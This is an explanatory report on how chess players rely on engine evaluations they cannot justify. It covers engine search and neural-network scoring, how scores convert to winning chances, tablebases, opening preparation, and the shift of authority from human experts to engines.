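# Using AI evaluations as an oracle when humans cannot state why a judgement holds

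## What does it mean to use an AI evaluation as an oracle?

A chess engine is a program that evaluates positions and recommends moves. The best engines play far better than any human, and players from club level to the world championship consult them to prepare for games and review past ones. An engine gives its evaluation as a number and a sequence of moves, with no argument for either, and players mostly believe it anyway.

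Viswanathan Anand, a five-time world chess champion, said in a 2026 interview with Lichess, a free chess website, that human players can no longer argue with engines. They can still disagree, he said, "but we have lost the ability to explain why" (quoted from the recording in Cui, Ling and Ng, 2026, *Communicating Chess Strategies in Natural Language*).

Read literally, the remark is about the human player. A grandmaster looks at a position that the engine scores as lost for Black, feels that Black is all right, but cannot produce the moves or the argument to support this. The engine gives no reason either, since its score and line of moves do not explain what is wrong with Black's position. The player usually accepts the engine's judgement anyway. The same could happen in any field where a program judges better than the people who use it. Chess is good for studying this because the gap in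 skill is so large and some positions have exact answers.

### The game, and how far engines are ahead

Two players, White and Black, move in turn. Each starts with sixteen pieces: a king, a queen, two rooks, two bishops, two knights and eight pawns. A player wins by checkmate, which means attacking the enemy king so that no move can save it. Many games between strong players end in a draw. "Material" means the pieces a side still has, which players measure in pawns: a knight is worth about three and a queen about nine. Chess has no chance or hidden information, so every position has a definite value under perfect play: a win, a draw or a loss. Nobody can work out that value for most positions, but programmers have computed it for all endings with very few pieces and stored the results in databases called tablebases.

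Miller, Yampolskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety*, write that serious contests between humans and machines ended around 1997, when IBM's Deep Blue beat the reigning champion, Garry Kasparov, by 3.5 to 2.5. In 2014 Hikaru Nakamura, then rated fifth in the world, lost 1.5 to 0.5 to the free engine Stockfish, which started both games a pawn short.

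Ratings give a rough idea of how far engines are now ahead of humans. The CCRL list, which rates engines by their games against one another, puts Stockfish at about 3650; Nakamura's rating in 2014 was 2798. In the Elo system, a player who is *d* points weaker should score 1/(1 + 10^(*d*/400)) points per game, so a player 850 points weaker should score less than one point in a hundred games. This estimate is rough because engines and humans earn their ratings in separate pools, but nobody disputes that engines are stronger. In 2024 the International Computer Games Association retired its world championship for chess programs, saying that stronger engines no longer had research value.

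### Verdicts, reasons and oracle use

In this report, a *verdict* is a machine's judgement of quality (a score, a ranking of moves, a yes or a no) considered apart from any reason for it. A *reason* is something a person can state that shows another competent person, at least in part, why the verdict holds. In chess, "Black's king has no shelter" is a reason, and so is "White wins a knight in three moves" if the moves are given. "The engine is very strong" is not a reason, though it may be excellent evidence that the verdict is true. It supports every verdict of that engine equally, so a player learns nothing about the position from it.

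*Oracle use* is believing or acting on a verdict because of where it comes from, without having a reason one could state. The source does not have to be a machine. In Conversations with Tyler (2023), the economist Tyler Cowen's interview series, Anand described the fifth game of his 2008 world chess championship match against Vladimir Kramnik. His trainer, Radek Wojtaszek, had spent the night on a line he thought terrible and found one rook move that did not lose immediately. He showed it to Anand shortly before the game. When the position came up, Anand did not much trust it, but he played the move because his trainer had told him it worked. He won the game.

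If Anand had worked through the variations until he could see for himself that the rook move held, he would have been checking the judgement and would no longer have needed Wojtaszek's word. *The Engine Is An Oracle*, a Lichess article for amateur players, recommends working with engines this way. It describes playing a few moves on the board when a verdict makes no sense, and looking at the engine's replies until the point becomes clear. It also sets an exercise in which the player says what best play is for both sides and why, then names the plausible alternatives and explains why they are worse. Checking of this kind usually leaves some reliance on the engine, because the engine supplies the replies and the player stops once the final positions look clear to him.

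Accepting an explanation is different again. Suppose a commentator tells a player that Black is losing because the bishop can never get out, and the player believes it. He can now state a reason, but he has not tested it. He is trusting the commentator instead of the engine, and the commentator may have seen the score first and thought of the bishop afterwards. Cui and colleagues warn that a plausible description of an engine's strategy can leave out details that the result depends on. A player can therefore accept a correct verdict with a false explanation of it, and be worse off at the board than someone who knows he has no explanation.

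The Lichess article was a reply to Chris Chabris, who had said on a podcast that the chess engine is not an oracle. The article defends the comparison because in stories the prophecy usually comes true and the person who hears it comes to harm by misapplying it. The word also has two separate technical senses. In computation theory, as the essay *Alan Turing* explains, Turing's oracle of 1939 is an imagined device that performs a step no computer could perform. In AI safety, an oracle is a system that only answers questions, perhaps only with yes or no, a restriction that *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) discusses as a way to limit what a very capable system can do. "Oracle use", by contrast, describes an attitude that a user can take towards any program.

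### How a reason can be missing

Sometimes a judgement has a complete reason that can be put in plain terms, but the reason is a calculation too long for anyone to read. *Truth from Zero* (2017) compares a claim such as "White can win in 15 moves" to a theorem, and treats the engine's search through possible continuations as the search for a proof. The proof would consist of steps that a beginner could follow individually: a move for White, then an answer to every reply Black could make, and so on until every branch ends in checkmate.

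The trouble is the number of steps. Cui and colleagues put the usual number of legal moves at about 35. Black replies 14 times in a 15-move win, so a proof that wrote out every sequence would have 35^14 lines, or roughly 4 × 10^21. Real proofs are much smaller, because many replies lose immediately and different orders of moves lead to the same position. But even with only three replies at each turn, there would be 3^14 lines, or nearly 4.8 million.

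In other cases the main obstacle is that the reason is not in human terms, rather than its length. Programmers used to write a chess engine's evaluation by hand. Miller and colleagues give examples of its rules: a knight counts as three pawns, a rook gains value on a column free of pawns, and two pawns stacked on one column lose value. Anyone could break such a score down and see what contributed to it.

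In 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaZero, which started with only the rules and formed its evaluation by playing against itself. It stores what it learned in the weights of a neural network, the many numbers that training adjusts. Stockfish adopted a neural network in 2020 and dropped its hand-written evaluation entirely in 2023. Its weights are public, but they contain no entry for a weak king. Kasparov wrote of AlphaZero in 2018 that "Explainability is still an issue", as Laursen (2018) reported.

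The remaining possibility is that no summary shorter than the calculation exists. Many long calculations do have one. White may need many moves to give checkmate with an extra queen, but "White is a queen ahead" is a true and sufficient reason to judge the position won, and a player can apply it without calculating. Other wins seem to depend on many particulars that no general statement covers. Tablebase endings are the clearest example, because they involve no neural network and the answers are exact. Miller and colleagues, drawing on a detailed study by John Nunn, note that perfect play even in these endings can look "foreign and outright weird" to a human. A player can look up which move wins and which one only draws, and still find no principle that separates them.

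Cowen raised a version of this idea with Anand, recalling that the French grandmaster Maxime Vachier-Lagrave had said AlphaZero showed how concrete chess is and how few generalisations hold. Anand agreed that "there are no general principles anymore." Players now have to judge one at a time the moves they used to reject on sight, and many of them turn out not to be bad. But Anand added almost at once that new principles do emerge, such as pushing the pawns at the edge of the board, which twenty years earlier would have looked like a lack of chess education.

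That qualification matters because players themselves cannot tell whether no summary exists or they have not found it yet. Anand hedged similarly about a variant of chess without castling (a special move that brings the king to safety), saying there were no general rules yet, "or we have not come that far". In one sense, every chess verdict also has a very short justification, since the rules fit on a page and determine the value of every position. So the claim that no summary exists must mean that there is none a person could *apply*, and for any given position that is a conjecture.

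In a modern engine these obstacles usually occur together, because the search examines a great many lines and the network scores the positions where they stop. It is still useful to distinguish them because they need different remedies. If the calculation is merely long, a good selection of lines may be enough. The network's weights need some kind of translation, but if no usable summary exists, even a perfect translation would not be short.

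### Knowing without being able to tell

People made judgements they could not justify long before they had engines. The chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi built a theory of knowledge around this fact. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) begins from the observation that "There are things that we know but cannot tell." A cyclist, for example, keeps his balance without being able to say how, and may ride well while holding a wrong theory of it. Knowledge that shows in skilled performance, although its holder cannot put it into words, is called *tacit knowledge*.

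Polanyi extends the idea from bodily skills to judgement. People can recognise a face among millions but can barely describe it. Lists of symptoms are useless to medical students until they have practised at the bedside under a teacher. He also cites experiments by the psychologists Lazarus and McCleary, who briefly showed people nonsense syllables and gave an electric shock after certain ones. The subjects came to anticipate the shock when a shock syllable appeared, but when asked which syllables these were, they named the wrong ones. An expert who is asked to explain a sound judgement may also give a false account of it.

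Polanyi argues that a skilled person relies on many small clues while attending to the whole they make up, and that attending to the clues themselves disturbs the performance. He accepts that some tacit knowledge can be made explicit, and that motion studies can identify some of what a skilled body does. But he holds that people acquire the skill before it is analysed and do not need the analysis to use it.

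Chess players know this from experience. Anand told Cowen that as a young man he very often found the correct move, but if anyone pressed him for the reason, "I didn't really know." Press Trust of India's *Deep Understanding Of Data True Differentiator In Modern Chess* (2026) reports him telling a chess workshop that the brain puts together more patterns "than we are able to explain". He also said that a player may have a new idea weeks after seeing the game it derives from, without noticing that he is copying.

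In a game he won against Levon Aronian in 2013, Anand instead went from a hunch to a reason. He had prepared the opening for an earlier match but had forgotten nearly all of it. He remembered an image of a knight on one particular square, but not the moves leading to it. He spent 25 minutes trying the candidate moves, found by elimination that he had to move a bishop, and then saw the variation in which the knight reached that square. After that, most of the rest followed quickly.

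### When the judge is stronger than every expert

Before engines, strong chess players also made judgements they couldn't explain, but other people could check them. A doctor with an unexplained hunch likewise has colleagues who can examine the same patient. Anand told Cowen that when he began to train seriously, around 1990, he worked with people strong enough to contradict him. One of them, Mikhail Gurevich, would stay up until three or four in the morning working on an unfinished game and brief Anand when he woke up. A player who doubts one of Stockfish's evaluations can propose a move, but the engine will have a reply, and no human is strong enough to overrule it.

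Apprenticeship also differs from using an oracle. On Polanyi's account, the pupil discovers through practice what the master could not tell him, and eventually can do what the master does. Chess players do learn from engines in this way, but no one has learned enough to do without them. Miller and colleagues mention, as an anecdotal impression, that top players have pushed the pawn on the king's edge of the board more often since AlphaZero.

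Computers have also largely replaced the work that used to produce reasons. In *Vishy Anand Interview*, on Chess.com, Anand says that the computer now finds in two seconds some of what took a team of four people one or two weeks of full-time work in 1995. A team that spent two weeks on a move had presumably also seen why the other moves failed, and the computer's move comes without those reasons.

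Deference to authority is not new. Anand recalled that players once thought a certain quiet pawn move absurd but accepted it because Bobby Fischer had played it. The computer, he said, is "the new stamp of approval." He does not always defer to it. He told Cowen that one early bishop move in a popular opening was nonsense, that he thought so even with the engine running, and that he learned nothing from the fact that it didn't lose at once. He offered no variation against it. His 2026 remark describes this kind of disagreement.

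Anand's account of the King's Indian, a defence for Black, shows how such questions now get settled, at least partly. Players had long sensed that the opening was unsound but could not quite prove it. Then engines scored it as lost, and later engines confirmed the score, but there was still no proof that a person could follow. Anand was not sure that this settled the matter, because computers "contradict themselves every couple of years". When an engine's verdict is overturned, it is usually by another engine, and he has to go back over his opening preparation with each new program and each new piece of hardware.

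## What does a chess engine's score say, and how is it produced?

For a given position, a chess engine typically returns a score, such as "+0.40", and a string of moves. A positive score favours White and a negative score favours Black. The unit is the pawn, so +0.40 is 40 *centipawns*, or hundredths of a pawn. The engine produces the score by searching through possible continuations and scoring the positions where it stops.

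### From the board to a number

On White's move, the engine lists White's legal moves, tries each one on an internal board, lists Black's replies, and continues like this for some number of *plies* (a ply is one move by one side). It then scores each final position by looking at that position alone. Before scoring, engines play out any pending captures, because counting the pieces in the middle of an exchange can be misleading. For example, if White's queen has just taken a knight and Black is about to take the queen, the count would show White three pawns better off, even though he is about to lose a piece worth nine pawns.

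Next, the engine has to turn many final scores into one. White wants the highest score and Black the lowest, so at each of Black's turns the engine takes the minimum and at each of White's turns the maximum. This is the *minimax* rule. Here is a tiny tree with invented numbers, in centipawns, where White has three candidate moves and Black has two replies to each:

| White's move | After Black's first reply | After Black's second reply | Value of the move |
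|---|---|---|---|
| Queen takes a pawn | +110 | −240 | −240 |
| Bishop develops | +40 | +65 | +40 |
| Pawn advances | +15 | +300 | +15 |

The queen capture is worth −240 because Black will play the second reply, although the first would favor White. The bishop move is worth +40 and the pawn move +15. White takes the best of the three, so the engine reports +40, with the bishop move and Black's first reply as its main line. The +40 is the score of a position two plies ahead, which the engine assigns to the current position.

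The engine then repeats the search, going one ply deeper each time, and users can watch the score and main line change as it runs. Suppose White's best follow-ups change the scores for Black's two replies to the bishop move from +40 and +65 to +90 and +55. Black now prefers the second reply, so the bishop move's value becomes +55, and the main line changes even though the recommended move stays the same.

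A shortcut called *alpha-beta* search lets the engine skip some replies without ever changing the answer. After the engine has found that the bishop move is worth +40, it looks at the pawn move and finds that Black's first reply gives +15. The pawn move can't be worth more than +15, whatever the second reply gives, so it is already worse than the bishop move and the engine can skip the second reply.

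It doesn't save nearly enough, though. With 35 legal moves at every turn, a search without shortcuts would reach about 2.25 trillion positions at a depth of 8 plies. The Stockfish team announced that version 18 of the engine can search over 500 million positions per second on the best hardware. At that speed, depth 8 would take about 75 minutes and depth 10 about two months.

Engines search much deeper than this by taking risks. The Stockfish FAQ describes three techniques. Pruning drops unpromising moves until a later, deeper search; reductions search doubtful moves less deeply; and extensions follow important moves, such as checks, beyond the nominal depth. At high depths, each extra ply multiplied Stockfish 15.1's work by only about 1.5. Since 1.5^50 is roughly 640 million, a search to "depth 50" takes little more than a second on the fastest machines.

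The drawback is that the engine ignores more than nine moves in ten. Stockfish's developers say it can miss a short checkmate that a plain minimax search would find at a much lower depth. So "depth 50" on the screen doesn't mean that the engine has checked everything that can happen in the next 25 moves.

### Scoring the final positions by hand-written rules

The engine's score depends on the scores at the ends of the lines, which Stockfish used to calculate with a hand-written formula. A page on the University of Vermont website reproduces part of the formula for middlegame positions. It is a sum of terms for the pieces and the squares they stand on, the pawns, mobility (roughly, how many moves the pieces have), threats, passed pawns (those with no enemy pawn left to stop them), space and the king. For most terms, the program subtracts Black's figure from White's.

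If, for example, the material term was +100, the mobility term +25 and the king term −85, the total would be +40, and a player could say that White is a pawn ahead with slightly freer pieces but has a worse king. That is a reason in the ordinary sense, but an incomplete one, because the sum doesn't explain why a worse king should subtract 85 centipawns rather than 60. Programmers had set the weights through tuning and test games. The sum also described the position at the end of the main line, so the player had to follow the moves to that position to understand the terms.

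### Stockfish's small network

The neural network that Stockfish adopted in 2020 does the same job. Stockfish's *Introducing NNUE Evaluation* explains that the old evaluation uses concepts "handcrafted by experts", while the new one relies on basic inputs and training. (NNUE stands for "efficiently updatable neural network", with the letters reversed.) In a test match of 60,000 very fast games, the version with the network won 24,193, lost 8,543 and scored 63 per cent of the points.

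Each input to the network represents one simple fact, that a certain piece is on a certain square while the king is on another. Tens of thousands of these facts are possible, but only a few are true at once, and an ordinary move changes only a handful. The engine can therefore update the network's first layer instead of recomputing it, and scoring a position takes less than a microsecond on an ordinary processor. Speed matters because a search needs hundreds of millions of these scores.

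Later versions have more informative inputs. Stockfish 18 added facts about which pieces are under threat, and Stockfish 19, released in September 2026, added facts about pairs of pawns. None of these inputs records that a threat is serious or that two pawns are weak, so they are not a return to the old concepts. Training determines how much each combination of facts counts, and no programmer has written the result down.

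The network learns to estimate the result of a search without doing the search itself. The programmers trained the 2020 version on millions of positions, each labelled with the score from a moderately deep search. More recent training has used hundreds of billions of positions, and for version 19 the Stockfish developers rescored all of them with a strong network from a rival engine, Leela. A player who checks one engine against the other is therefore not getting two fully independent evaluations.

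### The AlphaZero and Leela design

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is a volunteer project that began in 2018 as an attempt to reproduce DeepMind's AlphaZero. Like AlphaZero, it relies more on its network and less on the volume of search, and it examines far fewer positions than Stockfish does. For each position, a large network gives every legal move a probability, which estimates how promising the move is, and gives the position a value, which estimates how the game will end. Such networks normally need a graphics card.

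The search grows one position at a time. Starting from the position on the board, the engine goes down the tree and at each step picks the move with the highest sum of two numbers. The first is *Q*, the average value of the positions it has so far reached through that move. The second is a bonus for moves that it has tried less than their promise deserves:

bonus = *c* × *P* × √*N* / (1 + *n*)

Here *P* is the network's probability for the move, *N* is the number of visits to the current position, *n* is the number of those visits that continued with this move, and *c* is a constant that the programmers choose. When the engine reaches a position that is not yet in the tree, it runs the network on it and includes the resulting value in the averages of all the moves that led there.

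For example, suppose a position has had 100 visits and *c* is 1. One move has a probability of 0.60, 80 visits and an average of 0.55, on a scale where 1 is a win and 0 a loss. Its bonus is 0.60 × 10 / 81, or about 0.07, for a total of 0.62. Another move has a probability of 0.05 and one visit, which scored 0.40. Its bonus is 0.05 × 10 / 2 = 0.25, for a total of 0.65, so the engine visits it next. If that visit also scores 0.40, the move's bonus drops to about 0.17 and the engine goes back to the first move. When time runs out, the engine plays the move with the most visits.

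Because Leela averages, finding a strong reply lowers a move's score more slowly than in Stockfish. Suppose that four visits to a move have an average value of 0.55, and the fifth finds a strong reply that leaves the move worth only 0.10. Minimax would lower the move's value to 0.10 at once, while averaging lowers it to 0.46. The search then sends more visits to the strong reply, and the average keeps dropping. With enough visits the two methods tend towards the same result, but until then Leela's score is a blend of many positions and can't be traced to a single line.

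LCZero's *Win-Draw-Loss evaluation* (2020) explains that AlphaZero and the early Leela networks counted a draw as half a win, so their output was an expected score and not a probability of winning. A value of 0.5 could describe either a certain draw or a position that each side wins half the time, and the difference matters to a player choosing an opening. Leela networks since July 2019 give the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss separately, although most chess programs in 2020 could still display scores only in pawns.

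### What +1.00 means

When material dominated the handwritten formula, a score of +1.00 meant roughly "as good as an extra pawn". That connection is weaker now that engines use neural networks. Three groups have since worked out how scores relate to game results, and they reached quite different answers.

Lichess converts Stockfish's score into a winning chance with a formula that simplifies to

win chance = 1 / (1 + exp(−0.00368 × centipawns))

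For 75 centipawns, the exponent is −0.276 and the result is about 57 per cent. The result rises to 59 per cent for 100 centipawns and 61 per cent for 125. A level position gives 50 per cent even though many level games are drawn, so the percentage makes most sense as an expected score, with a draw counting as half a win.

Lichess converts centipawns to win percentages because a difference in centipawns means little by itself. A player who loses 300 centipawns from a level position drops from a 50 per cent chance of winning to 25 per cent, but the same loss from +1000 lowers the chance only from 97.5 per cent to 93. Lichess also uses the conversion to label moves as "inaccuracy", "mistake" or "blunder", which Stockfish does not do.

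The Lichess curve comes from games between players rated about 2300 on the site. Grandmasters are better at winning good positions. The blogger jk_182, in *Expected Score of Grandmasters based on Evaluation*, had Stockfish analyse about 4,500 recent tournament games and kept those in which the players were close in rating and at least one was above 2500. The same kind of curve fitted these games best with a constant of 0.007545, about twice the Lichess figure, which gives an expected score of 68 per cent at +1.00. With advantages of three pawns or more, the grandmasters dropped more half-points than even this curve predicted.

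The third answer comes from engines playing each other. With version 15.1, in December 2022, the Stockfish developers redefined the unit so that +1.00 means a 50 per cent chance of winning against an equally strong opponent. They fit the scale to a very large number of test games that Stockfish plays against itself. In the latest fit the chance of winning from a score of *s* pawns is close to

1 / (1 + exp((1 − *s*) / 0.2))

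for a position in which the players have exchanged about a quarter of the material. The chance of losing follows the same curve with the sign of *s* reversed. At 0.00 each side wins fewer than one game in a hundred, and the rest are draws.

| Score | Lichess players rated 2300: expected score | Grandmasters: expected score | Stockfish against itself: chance of winning | Stockfish against itself: expected score |
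|---|---|---|---|---|
| +0.75 | 57% | 64% | 22% | 61% |
| +1.00 | 59% | 68% | 50% | 75% |
| +1.25 | 61% | 72% | 78% | 89% |

The columns are not strictly comparable because the fits used different versions of the engine, but the contrast is large. An increase of half a pawn, from +0.75 to +1.25, more than triples the engine's chance of winning but gains the 2300-rated player only four points in a hundred.

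The scale also changes when developers refit it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260901-1504* (2026) reproduces the note that Robert Nurnberg, a Stockfish developer, wrote when he refitted the scale on 1 September 2026 with data from some two million games. A score of 78 centipawns would now appear as about 100. The refit changed only the displayed numbers, so the engine would play the same moves as before. A player who had judged an opening unpleasant but playable at +0.78 could now see it scored at about +1.00, even though nothing new had been discovered about it. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260115-2119* (2026) shows that the previous refit, in January, barely altered the scale.

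Stockfish, playing against itself, wins about half of the many positions it scores at +1.00. That 50 per cent is a frequency and not the exact value of any one position, since under perfect play every position is a win, a draw or a loss. For a single position, +1.00 is close to the least informative score, because wins and draws are equally common at that score. A score of 0.00 or +3.00 leaves much less doubt about the result. The developers expect 0.00 to approach a certain draw as engines improve. By the same logic, the whole curve relating score to win rate should get steeper, until a perfect player would have no use for scores between a certain draw and a certain win.

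The score also isn't a human's chance of winning. Lichess notes that Stockfish can evaluate whether a move is sound but not how hard it is to find. Two positions may both score 0.00 even though one is a draw after any sensible move and the other requires Black to find eight moves in a row that are each the only way to hold the draw. Most people would much rather have White in the second. The conversion formulas give both positions the same 50 per cent because they start from the score.

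### Tablebases, where the verdict is exact

For endings with up to seven pieces, counting the kings, tablebases give the exact result rather than an estimate. Programmers build them by working backwards from checkmate. A program first marks as lost every position in which the player to move is checkmated. It then marks as won every position from which the player to move can reach a lost position, and as lost every position in which every legal move gives the opponent a won position. The program repeats these last two steps until it finds nothing new to mark, and the remaining positions are draws. Captures lead to endings with fewer pieces, so programmers complete the smaller tables first.

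The result is a proof by exhaustion. Stockfish can look positions up in these tables during its search, and then its score is no longer an estimate. Since version 16, it has shown 200.00 for reaching a position the tablebase lists as won, minus a hundredth for each ply needed to reach it. A score of 199.50 means that the engine has found a forced route, 25 moves long, to such a position. The number is a code rather than a lead of 199 pawns, so the winning-chance formulas don't apply to it.

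The difference between an exact verdict and a very good estimate has decided a match between engines. In May 2019, Stockfish met Leela in the final of a knockout cup for chess programs. One game reached a seven-piece ending that was a draw according to the tablebase, but Stockfish made a mistake and lost it. Leela won the final 5.5 to 4.5.

Part of the strangeness that Miller and colleagues note in perfect endgame play comes from what the tables contain. Besides the result, many tables record the number of moves to checkmate or to the next capture or pawn move, and a program that follows this count will choose a win in 39 moves over a win in 40. It will do so even if the faster win starts by moving the king away from the action and the slower one follows a plan that a master would recognise. A human can often ignore the count and play the slower win without changing the result.

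In other positions only one move keeps the win, and the master has to play it whether or not he can find an idea behind it.

### Where the missing reasons are

For ordinary positions, the search tree contains part of the explanation a player would need. In the small tree above, the queen capture fails because of Black's second reply. A player would accept that as a reason, but he doesn't see it because the engine displays only the line for the move it recommends and discards the rest. He can find the reply by making the capture on the board and seeing how the engine responds. Stockfish can also display a line for each of several candidate moves, but its developers advise against this for anyone who wants the best possible move, because the engine then uses part of its computation to search the alternatives.

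The engine's preference for the bishop move over the pawn move is harder to explain, because no capture or trap separates them. Both lead to quiet positions, which the network scores at +40 after the bishop move and +15 after the pawn move. If the player follows the lines further, he may eventually reach something concrete, but often he finds only more quiet positions with scores. With the handwritten evaluation, he could have compared the two sums and found that the difference came from, say, the space term. Now it comes from the network's weights, and whether anyone can explain it in terms a player would recognise is a question for research on the networks.

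Engines differ in how much of the justification for a score is in the search tree and how much is in the network. Stockfish combines an enormous tree with a small network, so much of the support for its score consists of moves, which a patient player can at least replay. Leela has a smaller tree and a much larger network. Its recent networks reportedly play at grandmaster strength even when the engine evaluates only one position per move, which leaves no variations to examine.

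## How do experts use verdicts they cannot explain?

Competitive chess players may not consult an engine during a game. Professionals can run Stockfish on a position all week beforehand, but to use the engine's verdict at the board, they have to memorise the moves that go with it or understand the position well enough to work them out again.

### Preparing an opening

Before a game, a player looks up his opponent's past games in a database, picks out the openings the opponent usually chooses and analyses them with an engine. He wants a line that scores well and that the opponent probably hasn't studied. He saves the moves and the replies he expects in a file, which he memorises. Anand told ChessBase (2026), a chess software company and news site, that he was already connecting to remote engine servers around the time of his 2008 match against Kramnik. For his 2010 title match he also took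 heavy, powerful laptops, because he could not depend on the internet.

Chess masters often play their first 10 to 20 moves from memory, according to the technology news site TechSpot, and both players may know that the moves lead to an equal position. Preparation can also surprise an opponent. *When machines take over* (Anicker, 2025), a sociological study of professional chess, mentions a French grandmaster whose opponent sacrificed a piece 18 moves into the Frenchman's favourite opening. The opponent had prepared the sacrifice with a computer, so he did not have to decide during the game whether it was sound.

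Everyone can run the same engines on the same openings, so a good score gives no advantage by itself. Anand said that it is hard to create chances against someone who has prepared the same line, and that players therefore now look for unusual ideas. Players also have far too much to learn. At the workshop that Press Trust of India reported on, Anand asked how a player could make sense of 20 or 30 new conclusions a day.

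In the ChessBase interview, he answered that the top players probably differ in their ability to understand a few things really well. He cares less about whether those things are ultimately right, since much of what players know today will be outdated in a few years. This is surprising from someone who has relied on engines for decades, but it makes sense during a game, where a player can use a slightly wrong idea but can't use a correct score without finding the moves behind it.

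### Working until the score makes sense

After a game, players review their moves with the engine to find their mistakes. *The Engine Is An Oracle* advises amateurs to start with the big swings in the score. Moves within half a pawn of each other differ too subtly to worry about, and a change from +5 to +8 doesn't matter because both scores mean a clear win. But if the score jumps from 0 to +5 in one move, the player has missed something large and should be able to find out what it was.

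In *Conversations with the Gods*, the English grandmaster Jonathan Speelman (2022) describes doing this in a much harder position, a rook and pawn against rook ending. He first tried a couple of lines without the tablebase and reached a wrong conclusion. The tablebase then showed that only one move draws. He followed the drawing line, making the winning attempts he thought he would have made in a real game. Then he tried a slightly different defence, which the tablebase showed was lost. He looked for the cause and found that with the rook on a different file, the defender can't give check at the crucial moment.

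A tablebase contains only results, so Speelman had to work out the reason himself by comparing two similar defences with different outcomes. This takes skill, because a weaker player might not have known which alternative to try. The reason also covers only part of the verdict, since Speelman could now say why one defence fails but still depended on the tablebase for the claim that all the others fail.

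Sometimes the comparison produces no explanation, especially when two quiet moves differ by a fraction of a pawn. The player can then drop the line or memorise it without understanding it. Professionals often memorise such lines. Anicker quotes a commentator on the 2024 world championship who called the gap between a player's computer preparation and his own understanding "terrible", and blamed it on an assistant that is "far, far too strong for you."

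### Hitting spacebar

In some chess programs, pressing the space bar plays the engine's top move. TechSpot reports that Jan Gustafsson, a German grandmaster and trainer, calls uncritical reliance on the engine's suggestions "hitting spacebar". A player who keeps pressing the key gets a long line in which both sides play the engine's choice. He memorises the line, and it works as long as his opponent plays the same moves.

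Suppose that on move 12 the opponent plays a weaker move than the one the player prepared for. The engine would score the resulting position as better for the player than the line he learned, but his file contains no reply to the move and no explanation of why it is weak. He has to work out how to exploit it in a position he reached without thinking, and he may lose without ever understanding why.

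A bigger file only postpones the problem. A file that covers two replies at each of ten turns contains 1,024 lines, and one that covers three contains 59,049. The opponent can still take the game outside the file with one reasonable move that the player left out. Anicker reports that some players deliberately choose inferior moves so that they can play against the human instead of his computer as early as possible.

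INSEAD Knowledge's *Should AI Nudge You or Tell You What to Do?* describes a controlled experiment that found a similar effect within single games. About 300 players from 55 countries, including 36 titled players, played full games under three conditions. In some games the program showed the best move at certain critical moments. In others it only warned the player that the moment was critical, and in the rest it gave no help.

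Players who saw the best move usually played better on that move, but made more mistakes and took longer to decide on the following ones. Warnings helped less at the critical moment, but they also improved play on the moves that followed. A warning alone gave expert players more than 70 per cent of the benefit of a best-move tip, but helped weaker players less.

Nobody in this experiment had memorised a file, so forgetting can't explain the drop. The players may have tried less hard after receiving an answer, and one admitted he "got lazy". They may also have reached positions they would never have chosen and did not understand. The researchers call the drop the "uncharted waters" effect, which suggests the second explanation, but their account mostly stresses the first. Players still did better with either kind of help than with none.

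### When an equal position is harder for one side

The score assumes very strong play from both sides, but for a human the number of difficult moves ahead matters as much. In the earlier example, the position is scored 0.00, but Black has to find the only move that holds the draw eight times in a row. If he has a 90 per cent chance of finding each one, independently of the others, his chance of finding all eight is 0.9^8, or 43 per cent. White risks very little by playing on if he can hold the draw with any sensible move.

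Designers of programs that give advice face this problem too. Narayanan, Panjwani and colleagues, in *Improving Human Performance with Value-Aware Interventions*, point out that the optimal move is chosen on the assumption that optimal moves will follow, and a human may fail to find them. In reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from rewards, the worth of a move is its immediate reward plus the value of the position it leads to. The program estimates that value with a learned *value function*, which predicts how well things will turn out from a given position. That prediction should depend on who will play the position.

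Suppose one move leads to a position that an engine always wins, but that a certain club player would win 40 per cent of the time and otherwise lose. Another move leads to a position that engines draw, but in which the club player would score 55 per cent. A strong engine recommends the first move, and a program using a value function for that player recommends the second.

Professionals make this kind of judgement for themselves. Speelman gives an example from a game between Nakamura and Fabiano Caruana at the 2022 Candidates Tournament, which selects the challenger for the world title. Speelman's first reaction was that Black's line of pawns looked terrifying, though he thought the position was about equal. Nakamura, who was playing White, had done enough work to know that it was more balanced than it looked. Caruana made some mistakes, including giving up an important central square, and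 Nakamura won.

At the 2024 Candidates, Rameshbabu Praggnanandhaa played a move in the Ruy Lopez opening that engines had long rated below the usual ones. Peter Leko, a former world championship challenger who was commentating, said he hadn't seen the move in 25 years. The opponent had to think for himself, and Praggnanandhaa won. Nakamura tried something similar at the same event but only drew. These games illustrate the approach but are weak evidence of how often it works.

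Anicker cites research by Bilalić and colleagues, who were puzzled to find that elite players have become slightly less precise in recent years. He thinks the most likely cause is that players deliberately deviate from well-explored lines. Nobody seems to have tested this, but if he is right, a drop in engine-measured precision could partly reflect skill.

### Two views of the oracle

*The Engine Is An Oracle* compares engine verdicts with prophecy on the grounds that engines are right for all practical purposes in human games. It accepts that engines still err in a few kinds of position and disagree on fine points, but criticises amateurs who dismiss a verdict as "an engine move", as if Stockfish were playing some other kind of chess. Its author analyses about four fast games a day and can't remember the last time a verdict made no sense to him.

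The English grandmaster Luke McShane (2022), in *Wetware*, his chess column in The Spectator, is less happy with the comparison, although he does not dispute the verdicts. He complains that "when Stockfish is running, my brain goes to sleep", and that he can't remember a stream of answers if he hasn't asked any questions. He praises Andrew Hong, a 17-year-old grandmaster who was preparing a sharp opening line for a game at the US Junior Championships. McShane is sure that Hong spent hours at the computer, but gives the credit to a question Hong asked himself while away from it.

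The two disagree less than it seems, since both think that the engine is right and that a player has to work to benefit from it. Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the positions they have in mind. A fast amateur game is often decided by a lost piece or a missed checkmate, and playing out a few moves will show what happened. A grandmaster researching an opening spends much of his time on quiet positions, where this often doesn't work. Speelman's view is closer to McShane's. He writes that if a computer approves an opening line, it is very probably right, but that this doesn't help a player who hates the resulting position, unless the player has time to work out why the line is good.

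### Who decides whether a move is good

The sociologist Anicker studied how authority in chess has shifted to engines. He collected 271 hours of broadcast commentary, about 2.2 million words, from eleven top tournaments between 2013 and 2024. He searched it for words such as "engine" and "human", then read the key passages closely.

Commentators most often described an engine's evaluation with phrases like "the engine says" or "the computer says", which appear 158 times even though engines rarely produce sentences. Anicker doesn't object to such language, because treating a chess program as if it had plans and opinions is the easiest way to deal with it. A program treated this way has what he calls *weak agency*. It has *strong agency* when people also let its judgement settle whose moves count as good. In his account, humans and engines shared that authority until neural networks arrived,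 and engines have held it alone since.

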